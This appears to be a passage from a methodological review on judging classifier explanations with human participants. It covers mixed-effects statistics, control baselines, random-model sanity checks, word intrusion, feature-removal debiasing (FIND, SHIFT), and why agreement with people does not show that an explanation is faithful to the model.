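Ignoring the grouping can reverse a conclusion. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the output of eight systems. A test that treated the annotators as fixed found strong evidence of differences between the systems ($p < 10^{-16}$). A test that treated them as a sample of possible annotators found no significant differences ($p = 0.76$), because the annotators disagreed about the systems more than the systems differed on average. *Who and What?* (2026) re-ran an earlier analysis of how annotators' backgrounds affect their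 ratings, and none of the effects it had found significant remained so once the model allowed for differences between individual annotators.

Guesses are independent even when one person makes many of them, as long as that person has no fixed habits. A binomial test can therefore still reject the hypothesis that everyone was guessing. But a few knowledgeable participants who gave many answers could produce that result, so it doesn't show that people in general agree with the explanation.

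### Allowing for both people and items

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes one remedy, clustered standard errors, which adjust the standard error using every pair of answers from the same group. The standard error grows if the two answers in a pair tend to lie on the same side of the average. It stays the same if answers within a group are unrelated, and if they are identical, each group counts as one observation.

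This version handles only one kind of grouping at a time and works badly with few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a common minimum, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. The 2020 study has enough participants (72) to meet that minimum but too few filters (20). For small datasets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ.

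Mixed-effects models handle people and items together. The simplest one for right-or-wrong answers is

$$\ln \frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that participant $i$ matches the explanation on item $j$. The constant $\beta$ describes a typical participant and item, $u_i$ is higher for participants who match more often, and $v_j$ is higher for easier items. Guessing among four options with one right answer corresponds to $\beta = \ln(1/3) \approx -1.1$, with no differences between people or items.

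The logarithm keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging* points out that ordinary methods for averages can give impossible intervals, such as 65% to 115% around a score of 90%. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that before such models were available, researchers usually ran two separate analyses, one to generalise to new participants and one to generalise to new items.

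Researchers comparing two explanation methods also have to decide whether to include a "random slope", which lets the size of the effect vary from person to person. For example, one participant may find LIME much clearer than LRP while another sees no difference. According to *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, adding slopes tends to reduce false alarms but can make real differences harder to detect.

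Resampling is an alternative to fitting such a model. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) treats the data as a table with, for example, a row for each participant and a column for each filter. For the 2020 study, the procedure would draw 72 participants at random, allowing repeats, and then 20 filters in the same way. It would calculate the agreement from the answers where the chosen rows and columns meet, counting repeats as often as they were drawn. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

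*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) calculates that, for this kind of table, about 40% of the participant-filter pairs appear in any one draw. No resampling method is exact when people and items are crossed in this way. This one usually gives intervals that are slightly too wide, according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), which is safer than giving intervals that are too narrow.

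More answers from the same people can't make up for having few people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that earlier methods for planning studies treated answers to different items as independent, and recommends having more annotators respond to each item. The number of filters is harder to increase, because a network with 20 filters has only those 20 to show. To find out whether high agreement is typical of such networks, researchers would have to train several and test the filters of each.

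## What people can answer without the explanation

Most people would put "goalkeeper" under sports without knowing anything about the classifier, so the guess rate is too low a baseline for words with an obvious class. A better baseline is a control condition that removes or replaces the informative part of the explanation and measures how well people still score.

### A word list made without the model

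One control is a list that assigns each word to a class without using the classifier. To make the list, researchers could ask a separate group of people which class each word supports and keep the most common answer, or count how often each word occurs with each class in labelled texts from another source. For reviews, they could use the AFINN word list. The classifier's own training texts are less suitable, because a list made from them would contain the same accidental patterns that the classifier learned.

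Suppose an explanation assigns 100 words to four classes, and the list gives the same class for 80 of them. One group of participants sees only the words. Another group also sees the word cloud of the filter that picked out each word. These are their invented results:

| | Words | Matches, word only | Matches, word and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and explanation agree | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| List and explanation differ | 20 | 2 | 12 |
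| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 |

"Goalkeeper" is one of the 80. "Jaguar" might be one of the 20. It suggests wildlife and therefore science, but a cloud containing "Ford shares" and "car sales" suggests business.

Corrected for guessing, the second group's 90% becomes 0.87. But the first group scored 80% without any clouds, and using that as the baseline in the same formula gives (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.50. All of the improvement came from the 20 words on which the list and the explanation differ, so a test with more such words would reveal more about the clouds.

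In Albini and colleagues' phrase-to-class task, participants scored over 96% without seeing anything about the classifier, so they could answer nearly every question without an explanation. With word clouds, they scored over 97%. The two tasks used different material and left almost no room for improvement, but the word clouds can't have added much.

Randomly chosen words do the same job when an explanation selects words from a text, as in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's 2019 study.

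### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

Another control keeps the explanation method but replaces the model. Researchers can explain a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels, where an article about football is no more likely to be labelled Sports than any other article. If people agree with these explanations about as often as with explanations of the original network, their agreement is little evidence of what the original network learned.

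A completely random network is an easy control to beat in a cloud-to-class task. Its final layer links filters to classes at random, so people will match those links about as often as they would by guessing. A network with random filters but a normally trained final layer is harder to beat. One of its filters may happen to respond to "goalkeeper", and training will probably give that filter a positive weight for Sports because the word mostly occurs in sports articles. People would agree with that link even though the filter was never trained.

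Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. For each feature, another language model wrote a description based on texts that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts really activated the feature.

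In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred, so the judge wasn't simply accepting everything.

This may explain why random networks do so well. They turn a word into a similar pattern of activity each time it appears, and an autoencoder can learn to detect that pattern. One feature of a random copy responded to "small" and another to "tasks". A third responded to "Stark" in the names of an orchestra, a lighting company and the film character Tony Stark. People could easily see that the examples for this third feature share the word "Stark", although the feature doesn't correspond to any topic.

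In later layers, the trained model's features became less tied to single words while the random copies' features did not, a difference the scores didn't capture. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. The gap between trained and random models was also wider in the smallest models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) directly compared the features of one small Pythia model with those of a random copy and found only a little similarity.

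Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version they fixed the directions that represent features at random values, and in another they let these directions move only slightly from a random start. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also did about as well (0.73 against 0.72) when the researchers used features to edit the model's behaviour. Both papers recommend random baselines as a routine check, which would also suit studies with human participants.

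### A two-option task without the useful images

Studies of image classifiers have measured how well people do without the explanation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy activated a certain unit of the network more strongly. People who also saw nine synthetic pictures of what the unit responds to were right 67% of the time. A control group without these pictures was right 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so ten of the 17 points above chance did not depend on the explanation.

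People without an explanation may assume that the unit responds to the main object and pick the copy where more of that object is visible. The researchers turned several such strategies into fixed rules, including one that picks the copy whose square is further from the centre. Like the word list, these rules produce answers without access to the model.

In a more common design, people see nine images that activate a feature strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this task to compare nine image models, with 50% as the baseline.

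*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested that baseline on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The strongly activating images were replaced with ones from the middle of the ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry little or no information about the feature. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32.

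The weakly activating images were still on the screen, so participants could answer by elimination. If these images show corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can reject that one and choose the other. The answer is probably right, but the participant has learned only that the feature does not detect corn. Elimination works best when a feature's weakest images resemble each other, which may happen more often in ResNet-50.

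The 95% intervals, 58.1% to 62.0% for ResNet-50 and 51.3% to 55.9% for ViT-B/32, are calculated as if all answers were independent, although each person gave 40. If answers from the same person were even slightly correlated (a $\rho$ of 0.05 in the design effect), the ViT-B/32 interval would widen to about 49.7% to 57.5%, which includes chance (50%). The ResNet-50 result would remain clearly above chance.

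The 2023 scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues say the ranking reverses once each score is compared with its own baseline. Whether it does depends on how the comparison is made:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in 2023 | 83% | 80% |
| Control score | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Corrected score | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| Odds of a right answer, relative to control | 3.3 times | 3.5 times |

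Subtraction puts ViT-B/32 ahead. (The paper gives ViT-B/32's lead over the baseline as 27 points, probably because the unrounded score was slightly above 80%.) The correction formula, with the control score in place of the guess rate, puts ResNet-50 ahead by 0.006, which is too small to mean anything because rounding the 2023 scores could change the order.

The formula seems the better choice. If people had answered every question correctly for both models, subtraction would put ViT-B/32 ahead, by 46.4 points to 40, just because its baseline was lower. The formula would give both models a score of 1. It assumes that people who learn nothing from the strongly activating images do as well as the control group, which is reasonable if they fall back on elimination. By this measure, the two models are about equally interpretable. The original three-point lead was weak evidence because most of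 the differences between models in the 2023 study were not statistically significant.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-option task with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. Participants either click where they think a feature appears in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. General knowledge can still help with clicking. Chance is defined as the feature's average activity across the image, so someone who always clicks on the main object may score above chance. The description task has a stricter baseline, in which descriptions are paired with images of other features. An automatic measure of how well descriptions fit images averaged 0.19 for these mismatched pairs and between 0.253 and 0.274 for the real pairs, depending on the model.

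### How the wrong options set the difficulty

Some wrong options are easier to eliminate than others. Suppose a filter responds to phrases about rising earnings, and participants have to choose the word that fits its word cloud, in this case "profit". If the other option is a random word such as "umbrella", they only need to recognise the general topic. If it is a word such as "dividend", which belongs to the same topic but hardly affects the filter, they need a more exact idea of what the filter detects.

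Albini and colleagues use the strongest attacker in the phrase as the wrong option. This ties the question to the model, but the difficulty varies from trial to trial. Difficulty also depends on the choice of classes. "Goalkeeper" is easy to place among World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, but not among football, handball, hockey and water polo.

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), an early study of topic models, handled this problem carefully. A topic model finds topics in a collection of texts, and each topic gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The paper introduced the word-intrusion task, in which people see a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and try to find the intruder. "Apple" is easy to find among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow".

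The intruder had to have a low probability in the topic shown, so that it was unlikely to fit in by accident. It also had to have a high probability in some other topic, since people might otherwise pick it out just because it was rare. The researchers also removed proper nouns, because success in early trials depended too much on encyclopedic knowledge.

Eight people judged each set of six words, and the score was the share who found the intruder. Guessing would give an average score of 17%. One topic included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own top words. The score was below the guess rate because most people chose the same word, and the model had placed that word in the topic.

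The choice of intruder may also have affected the comparison between models. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to be related, did worst in this task even though it was generally the best at predicting unseen text. Chang and colleagues suggest that some of its intruders came from closely related topics. Those intruders would have been harder to spot, which would partly explain the model's low score.

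Researchers still use word intrusion. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds a version in which people decide whether a set of words comes from one topic or a mixture of two. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the task to the features of a small language model. They showed four short texts that activate a feature, with the activating words highlighted, and one intruder that doesn't, with random words highlighted. The random highlights may sometimes have given the intruder away. They took the test themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time on 56 features, where guessing would find it 20% of the time.

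In a harder version of the test, the intruder also activated the feature, but at a different strength from the other four texts. A language model taking this version scored 51% at best, when the four texts activated the feature most strongly and the intruder did so most weakly. When the four texts were weak examples, the model essentially never did better than guessing. Telling whether a feature is active is thus much easier than judging how active it is.

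In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found the same with people. At first, the two new images were the ones that activated the feature most and least in the entire collection. When the researchers kept the same explanations but chose slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile, scores dropped sharply. With synthetic pictures as the explanation, they fell close to chance. Albini and colleagues' matching-phrase task also used options that were far apart, so its 65.5% result might be lower with a harder choice.

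### How far people agree with each other

People's knowledge raises the baseline, and their disagreements lower the highest score an explanation can reach. If 80% of people assign a word to politics and 20% to social issues, an explanation can match at most 80% of the answers. With $h_{ic}$ as the share of people who choose class $c$ for word $i$, the ceiling for $N$ words is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_c h_{ic}$$

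When a task shows participants only the word, a list of their most common answer for each word gets the highest possible agreement score by construction. No explanation can score higher, however accurately it describes the model.

Agreement between pairs of people is usually lower than the highest agreement an explanation can reach with them, so it shouldn't be used as the ceiling. In the 80–20 example, two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while an explanation that picks politics agrees with 80% of people.

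When people highlight words in a text instead of choosing a class, the best score to expect from an explanation method also depends on whose highlights count as correct. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators marked the words that supported a given explanation in 201 pairs of sentences. The researchers measured overlap as the number of words both people had marked divided by the number either had marked. The two annotators had an overlap of 0.889 with each other, but 0.659 and 0.712 with the dataset's original highlights. An explanation method that scored 0.70 against the original highlights would therefore match them about as well as the annotators did.

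Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, studied this variation with 42 French-speaking readers. The readers classified press extracts as news or opinion and highlighted the words behind their choice. Even readers who chose the same class varied in what they highlighted. The researchers also trained 100 copies of a French language model that differed only in their random seed, and used LRP to explain their predictions. The readers agreed more than the copies did on the most important word, but the copies were more consistent when all the words counted.

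The copies still differed considerably. On opinion pieces, the word scores from one copy had an average correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.5 with the mean of the others. A study that compares people with a single trained network may therefore get a different result if the network is retrained.

The readers' agreement on the class also depended on their background. The first 26 were journalism students, and the researchers kept only extracts that all of them had put in the same class. The researchers then recruited 16 people from other backgrounds, six of whom classified one of the news extracts as opinion. The students' perfect agreement would therefore have overestimated agreement in a wider group.

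## What a mismatch can mean

Suppose an explanation marks a filter as supporting Business, but most participants choose Sports. The explanation may be wrong about the classifier, or it may accurately describe a classifier that has learned something odd. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warned in 2019 that a mismatch could come from a poor explanation method, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. They were discussing a benchmark that compared explanations with words experts had marked as relevant. The way researchers display a feature can also cause a mismatch.

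### Four causes and how to check for them

Researchers can test for a poor explanation method by swapping it for another and changing nothing else. On misclassified Amazon reviews in the 2019 study, LIME's words scored 0.64 and LRP's scored −0.01. Both methods explained the same predictions of the same network, and participants saw three single words each time, so the gap must come from how the methods chose the words. LIME's words weren't necessarily closer to what the network used. Deleting each method's words and comparing how much the class probabilities change would help show whether they were.

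In other cases the model is at fault. *FIND* reports that some participants read the word cloud for the restaurant-review filter as praise, though the classifier counted the filter as evidence for "negative". The classifier had a single final layer, so the researchers could read this link directly from the weights, without an attribution method that might have got it wrong. To check whether the model is at fault, researchers can switch the filter off and see whether the classifier does better on new texts.

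A confusing display is harder to identify as the cause of a mismatch. *FIND* offers a possible example in its paired word clouds for recurrent networks, which the researchers doubted. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features that people rated highest lowered macro F1 (an F1 score that gives every class equal weight) only from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. This is weak evidence, because these networks had many redundant features, and on a second task the highest-rated ten did matter most, if only slightly. A direct check would be to show people the same features in another form, such as whole sentences with the important words highlighted.

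Finally, people may not know about a pattern the model has found. One filter in a classifier of clothing reviews responded to phrases like "my 3 year old" and supported "positive", but the workers' votes did not put it in that class. Such phrases do appear often in positive reviews, for example "my 3 year old son loves this". Counting how often a phrase occurs in labelled texts of each class shows whether people have missed such a pattern.

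These checks are necessary because people are poor at recognising a bad model from its explanations alone. In the first task of their 2019 study, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed participants two copies of a text, each highlighting one classifier's evidence for the same predicted class, and asked which classifier was more reasonable. On Amazon reviews, one classifier had an F1 score of 0.90 and the other, which the researchers had barely trained, had 0.81. The nine explanation methods scored between −0.07 and 0.07, where guessing would score 0, and none did significantly better than random fragments.

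Phrases from LRP and DeepLIFT helped somewhat on arXiv abstracts when both classifiers were right, with scores of 0.24 and 0.22. When both were wrong, no method scored above 0.03. Participants also tended to prefer whichever explanation had more fragments, and some said they had marked down oddly placed highlights, so their answers partly reflected how the explanations were displayed.

### Why studies keep only confident, correct predictions

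When people's answers are the standard, an accurate explanation of a bad classifier gets a low score. Albini and colleagues therefore kept only confident predictions, and in the phrase tasks only correct ones, so that the network's faults would not count against the explanation. They accepted a network for reoffending data that was right only 70.2% of the time, saying that its accuracy did not matter because they only wanted to explain its internal mechanism. This is consistent with their stricter choice elsewhere, because no participants judged that network's explanations.

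Leaving out misclassified texts raises agreement. In the 2019 study, LRP's phrases scored 0.45 on correctly classified Amazon reviews and 0.08 on misclassified ones. If one prediction in ten were wrong, which is typical of a good classifier, the average score would be 0.41. Leaving out the errors would then add only 0.04, but it would hide how little the explanations agree with human judgements on misclassified reviews.

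Requiring high confidence may have a larger effect. A news article that a network labels Business with a probability of 0.98 probably contains several obvious business phrases, so a phrase picked from it will usually be easy to assign to a class. Albini and colleagues report agreement only for high-confidence predictions, which are the network's easiest cases, so the size of this effect is unknown.

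The selection also can't rule out every fault in the model, because a classifier can be confident and correct for a bad reason. One of the classifiers in *FIND* learned to recognise posts about atheism partly from names such as Keith and Gregg, which happened to occur in them. A post that mentions Keith could pass both filters, and people would still see no connection between the name and the class.

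### Switching off the features people disagree with

*FIND* asks people much the same question as the cloud-to-class task, but treats a mismatch as a fault in the model and removes the feature. Ten Mechanical Turk workers look at each filter's word cloud and choose the class it goes with. The researchers combine the answers and compare them with the weight matrix $W$, which links the filters to the classes. If people and weights disagree, they switch the filter off using a second matrix, $Q$:

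$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ contains the values of the 30 filters, $\mathbf{b}$ contains the constant for each class, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Every entry of $Q$ starts at one, and setting a filter's column to zero disconnects that filter from all classes. The researchers then retrain the last layer on the original data while keeping $Q$ and the earlier layers fixed. Retraining can adjust the weights on the other filters to partly compensate for the disabled filter, which stays disconnected.

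The first experiment tested whether people's answers say anything about how useful a filter is. The researchers trained networks on very little data (500 restaurant reviews, or 100 product reviews in four categories) so that some filters would be good and others bad. They ranked the filters by how well people's answers matched the weights, then disabled them in groups of ten. The figures are macro F1 scores, averaged over three networks:

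| Disabled filters | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | .732 | .829 |
| Highest-rated ten | .676 | .744 |
| Middle ten | .710 | .785 |
| Lowest-rated ten | .743 | .821 |
| All except the highest-rated ten | .705 | .754 |
| All except the lowest-rated ten | .599 | .556 |

Disabling the filters that people rated highest hurt performance most in both tasks, so the ratings reflected how useful the filters were. There is much less evidence that disabling the lowest-rated filters helps. The gain on restaurant reviews was 0.011, well below the standard deviation of about 0.04 across the three networks' scores. On product categories, the classifier got slightly worse.

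### Gender bias and the limits of a majority vote

The second experiment used short biographies of surgeons and nurses. The surgeons were mostly men and the nurses mostly women, so a classifier could use gender as a shortcut. Workers chose "surgeon", "nurse" or "it could be either" for each cloud, and the researchers told them not to treat gendered words as evidence. The researchers disabled a filter unless most workers chose the class that its weights supported.

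The researchers disabled 11.33 of the 30 filters on average. If the workers had voted at random among the three options, they would have matched the weights at most a third of the time, and the researchers would have disabled at least 20 filters. The workers therefore agreed with the networks far more often than they would have by chance, even though these networks were biased.

The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates. Counting "nurse" as the positive class, the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of surgeons that the classifier labels as nurses. The false-positive gap is

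$$\text{FPED} = \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{male}}\right| + \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{female}}\right|$$

where the subscripts restrict the rate to biographies with male or female terms. The false-negative gap does the same for nurses labelled as surgeons. Both are zero if the classifier makes errors equally often for men and women.

The researchers also had one annotator apply a stricter rule and disable every filter whose prominent phrases contained gendered words. They repeated the whole procedure on a dataset of abusive language, where classifiers tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive.

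| | Filters disabled | Macro F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | .950 | .250 | .338 |
| Biographies, workers' votes | 11.33 | .934 | .163 | .149 |
| Biographies, stricter rule | 12 | .933 | .118 | .085 |
| Abusive language, original | 0 | .783 | .232 | .212 |
| Abusive language, workers' votes | 12 | .770 | .303 | .220 |
| Abusive language, stricter rule | 18 | .743 | .205 | .184 |

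On the biographies, disabling filters based on the workers' votes reduced both gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy. The stricter rule disabled about the same number of filters but reduced the gaps further, so the choice of filters matters. Many of the filters the workers had kept responded to phrases like "she supervises nursing students". Most people would correctly match that phrase with "nurse", but the filter may also pass on the gender of "she".

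On abusive language, removing 12 filters based on the workers' votes made both gaps larger. Many of the filters they kept responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the classifier may have relied on these more heavily after the removal. Both the workers' judgements and the classifier's weights linked such filters to abuse, so a procedure that looks only for mismatches could not catch them.

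### When the same mismatch helps on one dataset and hurts on another

The filters that responded to names like Keith came from the third experiment, in which classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Based on the workers' votes, the researchers disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 filters. Macro F1 on other posts from the same newsgroups fell from 0.853 to 0.828. On a separate collection of web pages about the two subjects, it rose from 0.731 to 0.799.

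The names helped to classify newsgroup posts because the same people kept posting, but they are useless on other websites. Someone who tested the change only on newsgroup posts would conclude that the workers were wrong. To find out whether a mismatch reveals a fault, researchers need test data from the setting where they plan to use the model.

The clothing-review classifier shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. When the researchers disabled six filters, including the one for "my 3 year old", macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews and rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews.

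### The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

A well-known medical case is harder because no ordinary test set would have revealed the problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) discusses an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. One of the project's models consisted of readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

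The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor. But when the researchers asked them about the model's rule that asthma patients were at lower risk, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Caruana (2017) explains in a talk that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and that hospitals treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. This treatment lowers their risk of dying below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions might have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive.

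The explanation was not at fault, because the rule described exactly what the model did. The model's rule matched the data, but the doctors were still right about asthma. The mismatch arose because the data recorded what happens to patients after treatment, while the hospital needed to know what would happen without it. More data of the same kind would only have confirmed the rule. Seeing the danger required knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

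The project's neural networks were more accurate than the rules and had probably also learned that asthma lowers risk, but nobody could see this by inspecting them. Correcting a neural network for asthma alone would have left in place any similar patterns that the rules had missed. The team therefore decided to use only models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight.

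### Editing models that people can read

Several recent projects build models that experts can correct in this way. Explainable boosting machines predict an outcome by adding up a separate curve for each feature, plus some terms for pairs of features. An expert who finds a curve implausible can redraw it without retraining the rest. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) proposes this for detecting storm clouds in satellite images, and *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) does it for ground movement in earthquakes. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) first trains the most accurate model possible, then removes or adds terms on expert advice, even though this may reduce accuracy.

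*IDEA* (2026) applies the idea to language models' decisions, representing them as a logistic regression over named factors. Users can add or remove factors, or set how much a factor should change the probability of an outcome, averaged over all combinations of the other factors. This average change is easier to judge than a raw weight.

In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), clinicians review the factors a model has learned alongside the patients it got wrong, then guide the search for replacement factors. Seeing both should make it easier to tell a strange but useful factor from a harmful one.

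This depends on people correcting the right things. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. It studied models that first detect concepts and then predict a class from them, and let participants correct the concepts. The odds that a participant would step in were about five times as high when the model had detected the concepts wrongly. But judging whether a concept is present is easier than judging whether it should count towards a class.

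### Removing features from language models

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach of *FIND* to a small language model, Pythia-70M, using biographies from the same source. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal values using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. Of the 67 sparse-autoencoder features and other components that mattered most to the classifier, they judged 55 irrelevant to the profession and switched them off, a method they call SHIFT.

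*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on larger models, including Gemma-2-9B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses, and on whichever of these four groups had the lowest accuracy.

| | Pythia-70M, all | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, all | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
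|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Features switched off | 88.5% | 76.0% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 96.0% | 90.3% |

After retraining, both classifiers did about as well overall as ones trained on balanced data. Yin and colleagues' own method finds the important features with less computation but still relies on people to pick out the gendered ones. It reached 96.9% on Gemma-2-9B.

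Marks and colleagues also chose 55 of the 67 features automatically, using labelled data to find those that contributed most to predicting gender. Overall accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with their own selection. They take this as a sign that their judgements were informative, but any two selections of 55 from 67 must share at least 43 features, so similar results are not surprising. The human selection did better on the worst group, with 76.0% accuracy against 62.9%.

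A stronger reason for caution is that the researchers judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the problem. *FIND* used outside workers, and its results on abusive language show how much they can miss. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT, in which a small classifier replaces the human judges and picks the features to remove. The classifier is trained to detect the unwanted signal, so someone has to know beforehand what that signal is.

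### When a removed shortcut comes back

Retraining did not bring the gender shortcut back in these language models, but it can bring shortcuts back in other models. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six users to mark concepts that image classifiers should not rely on. One of the classification tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in a dataset where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land.

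Removing the marked concepts raised accuracy on the worst group from 71.9% to 74.4% for a classifier with 100 to 200 concepts, but lowered it from 25.8% to 13.9% for one with only 10 to 30, probably because that classifier had little else to use. Ordinary retraining raised the smaller classifier's accuracy to 33.2%, but new background concepts such as "water" and "bamboo" replaced the ones users had removed.

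To solve this, Enouen and Galhotra also change the training data. Their method measures how strongly each training picture shows the marked concepts, then gives more weight to pictures that break the pattern, such as a waterbird on land. It also blends unwanted backgrounds into some of the other pictures. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 79.4% for the larger set of concepts and 51.9% for the smaller one, although the second figure varied widely between sessions. When a language model marked the concepts instead of the six users, accuracy for the smaller set was 58.3%, so spotting a background in a list of bird features may not require a person.

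## Why agreement does not show that an explanation is true of the model

To find out whether a shortcut mattered, the researchers in these projects had to switch it off and run the model again. An agreement score involves no such step. If an explanation assigns word $i$ to class $e_i$ and a participant assigns it to class $h_i$, agreement over $N$ words is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[h_i = e_i]$$

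where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The formula contains the explanation and the people but not the model. The model can affect the score only by affecting the explanation, and a high score doesn't show that it did.

A method could use only the classifier's predicted class and list the words in the text that people most associate with that class. For an article classified as Sports, it might list "goal" and "coach". Almost everyone would match these words to Sports, so the method would score near the top, as a list of people's own most common answers does. Testing it on wrong predictions would not reveal that it ignores the rest of the classifier, because most misclassified texts contain a few words that fit the wrong class, and the method would list those.

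### A classifier that reads the byline

Suppose a classifier sorts news into Sports and World. In its training data, nearly all the stories from one agency, Norden Press, were about sport, so the classifier learned to rely on the agency's name. It also learned a slightly negative weight for "coach" in the Sports class, because several World stories were about coach crashes.

The headline is "Norden Press: Coach hails late goal in Madrid". With two classes, only a word's Sports weight minus its World weight matters. This difference is +3.0 for the agency's name, +0.4 for "goal", −0.1 for "coach", −0.5 for "Madrid" and zero for the other words.

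| Text given to the classifier | Sports score minus World score | Probability of Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Whole headline | +2.8 | 94% |
| Without "goal" and "coach" | +2.5 | 92% |
| Without the agency's name | −0.2 | 45% |
| Only "goal" and "coach" | +0.3 | 57% |

Suppose a model classifies a text as Sports. One explanation lists "goal" and "coach" as support for that class, and another lists "Norden Press", an agency participants have never heard of. Perhaps 98% of participants would match "goal" and "coach" to Sports, while about half would match "Norden Press" to it, so the first explanation would score much higher on agreement. But the second is more accurate, because in this model "coach" counts against Sports, "goal" makes little difference, and deleting the agency's name changes the prediction to World.

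An editor needs the explanation that people find odd. If Norden Press starts to cover politics, adding its name to a story will raise the probability of Sports from 18% to 82%. More participants, or more careful ones, would not help, because they don't know what the agency wrote about in the training data.

A match can still be some evidence of faithfulness. How much depends on what an unfaithful method would have scored:

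$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

Suppose faithful explanations of a classifier match people's answers 80% of the time, because the classifier uses some odd cues. If the alternative is a method that picks words at random and matches 50% of the time, a match multiplies the odds that the explanation is faithful by 1.6. If the alternative picks words typical of a class and matches 95% of the time, a match multiplies those odds by 0.84, so it is slight evidence against faithfulness.

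### The case against aiming for plausibility

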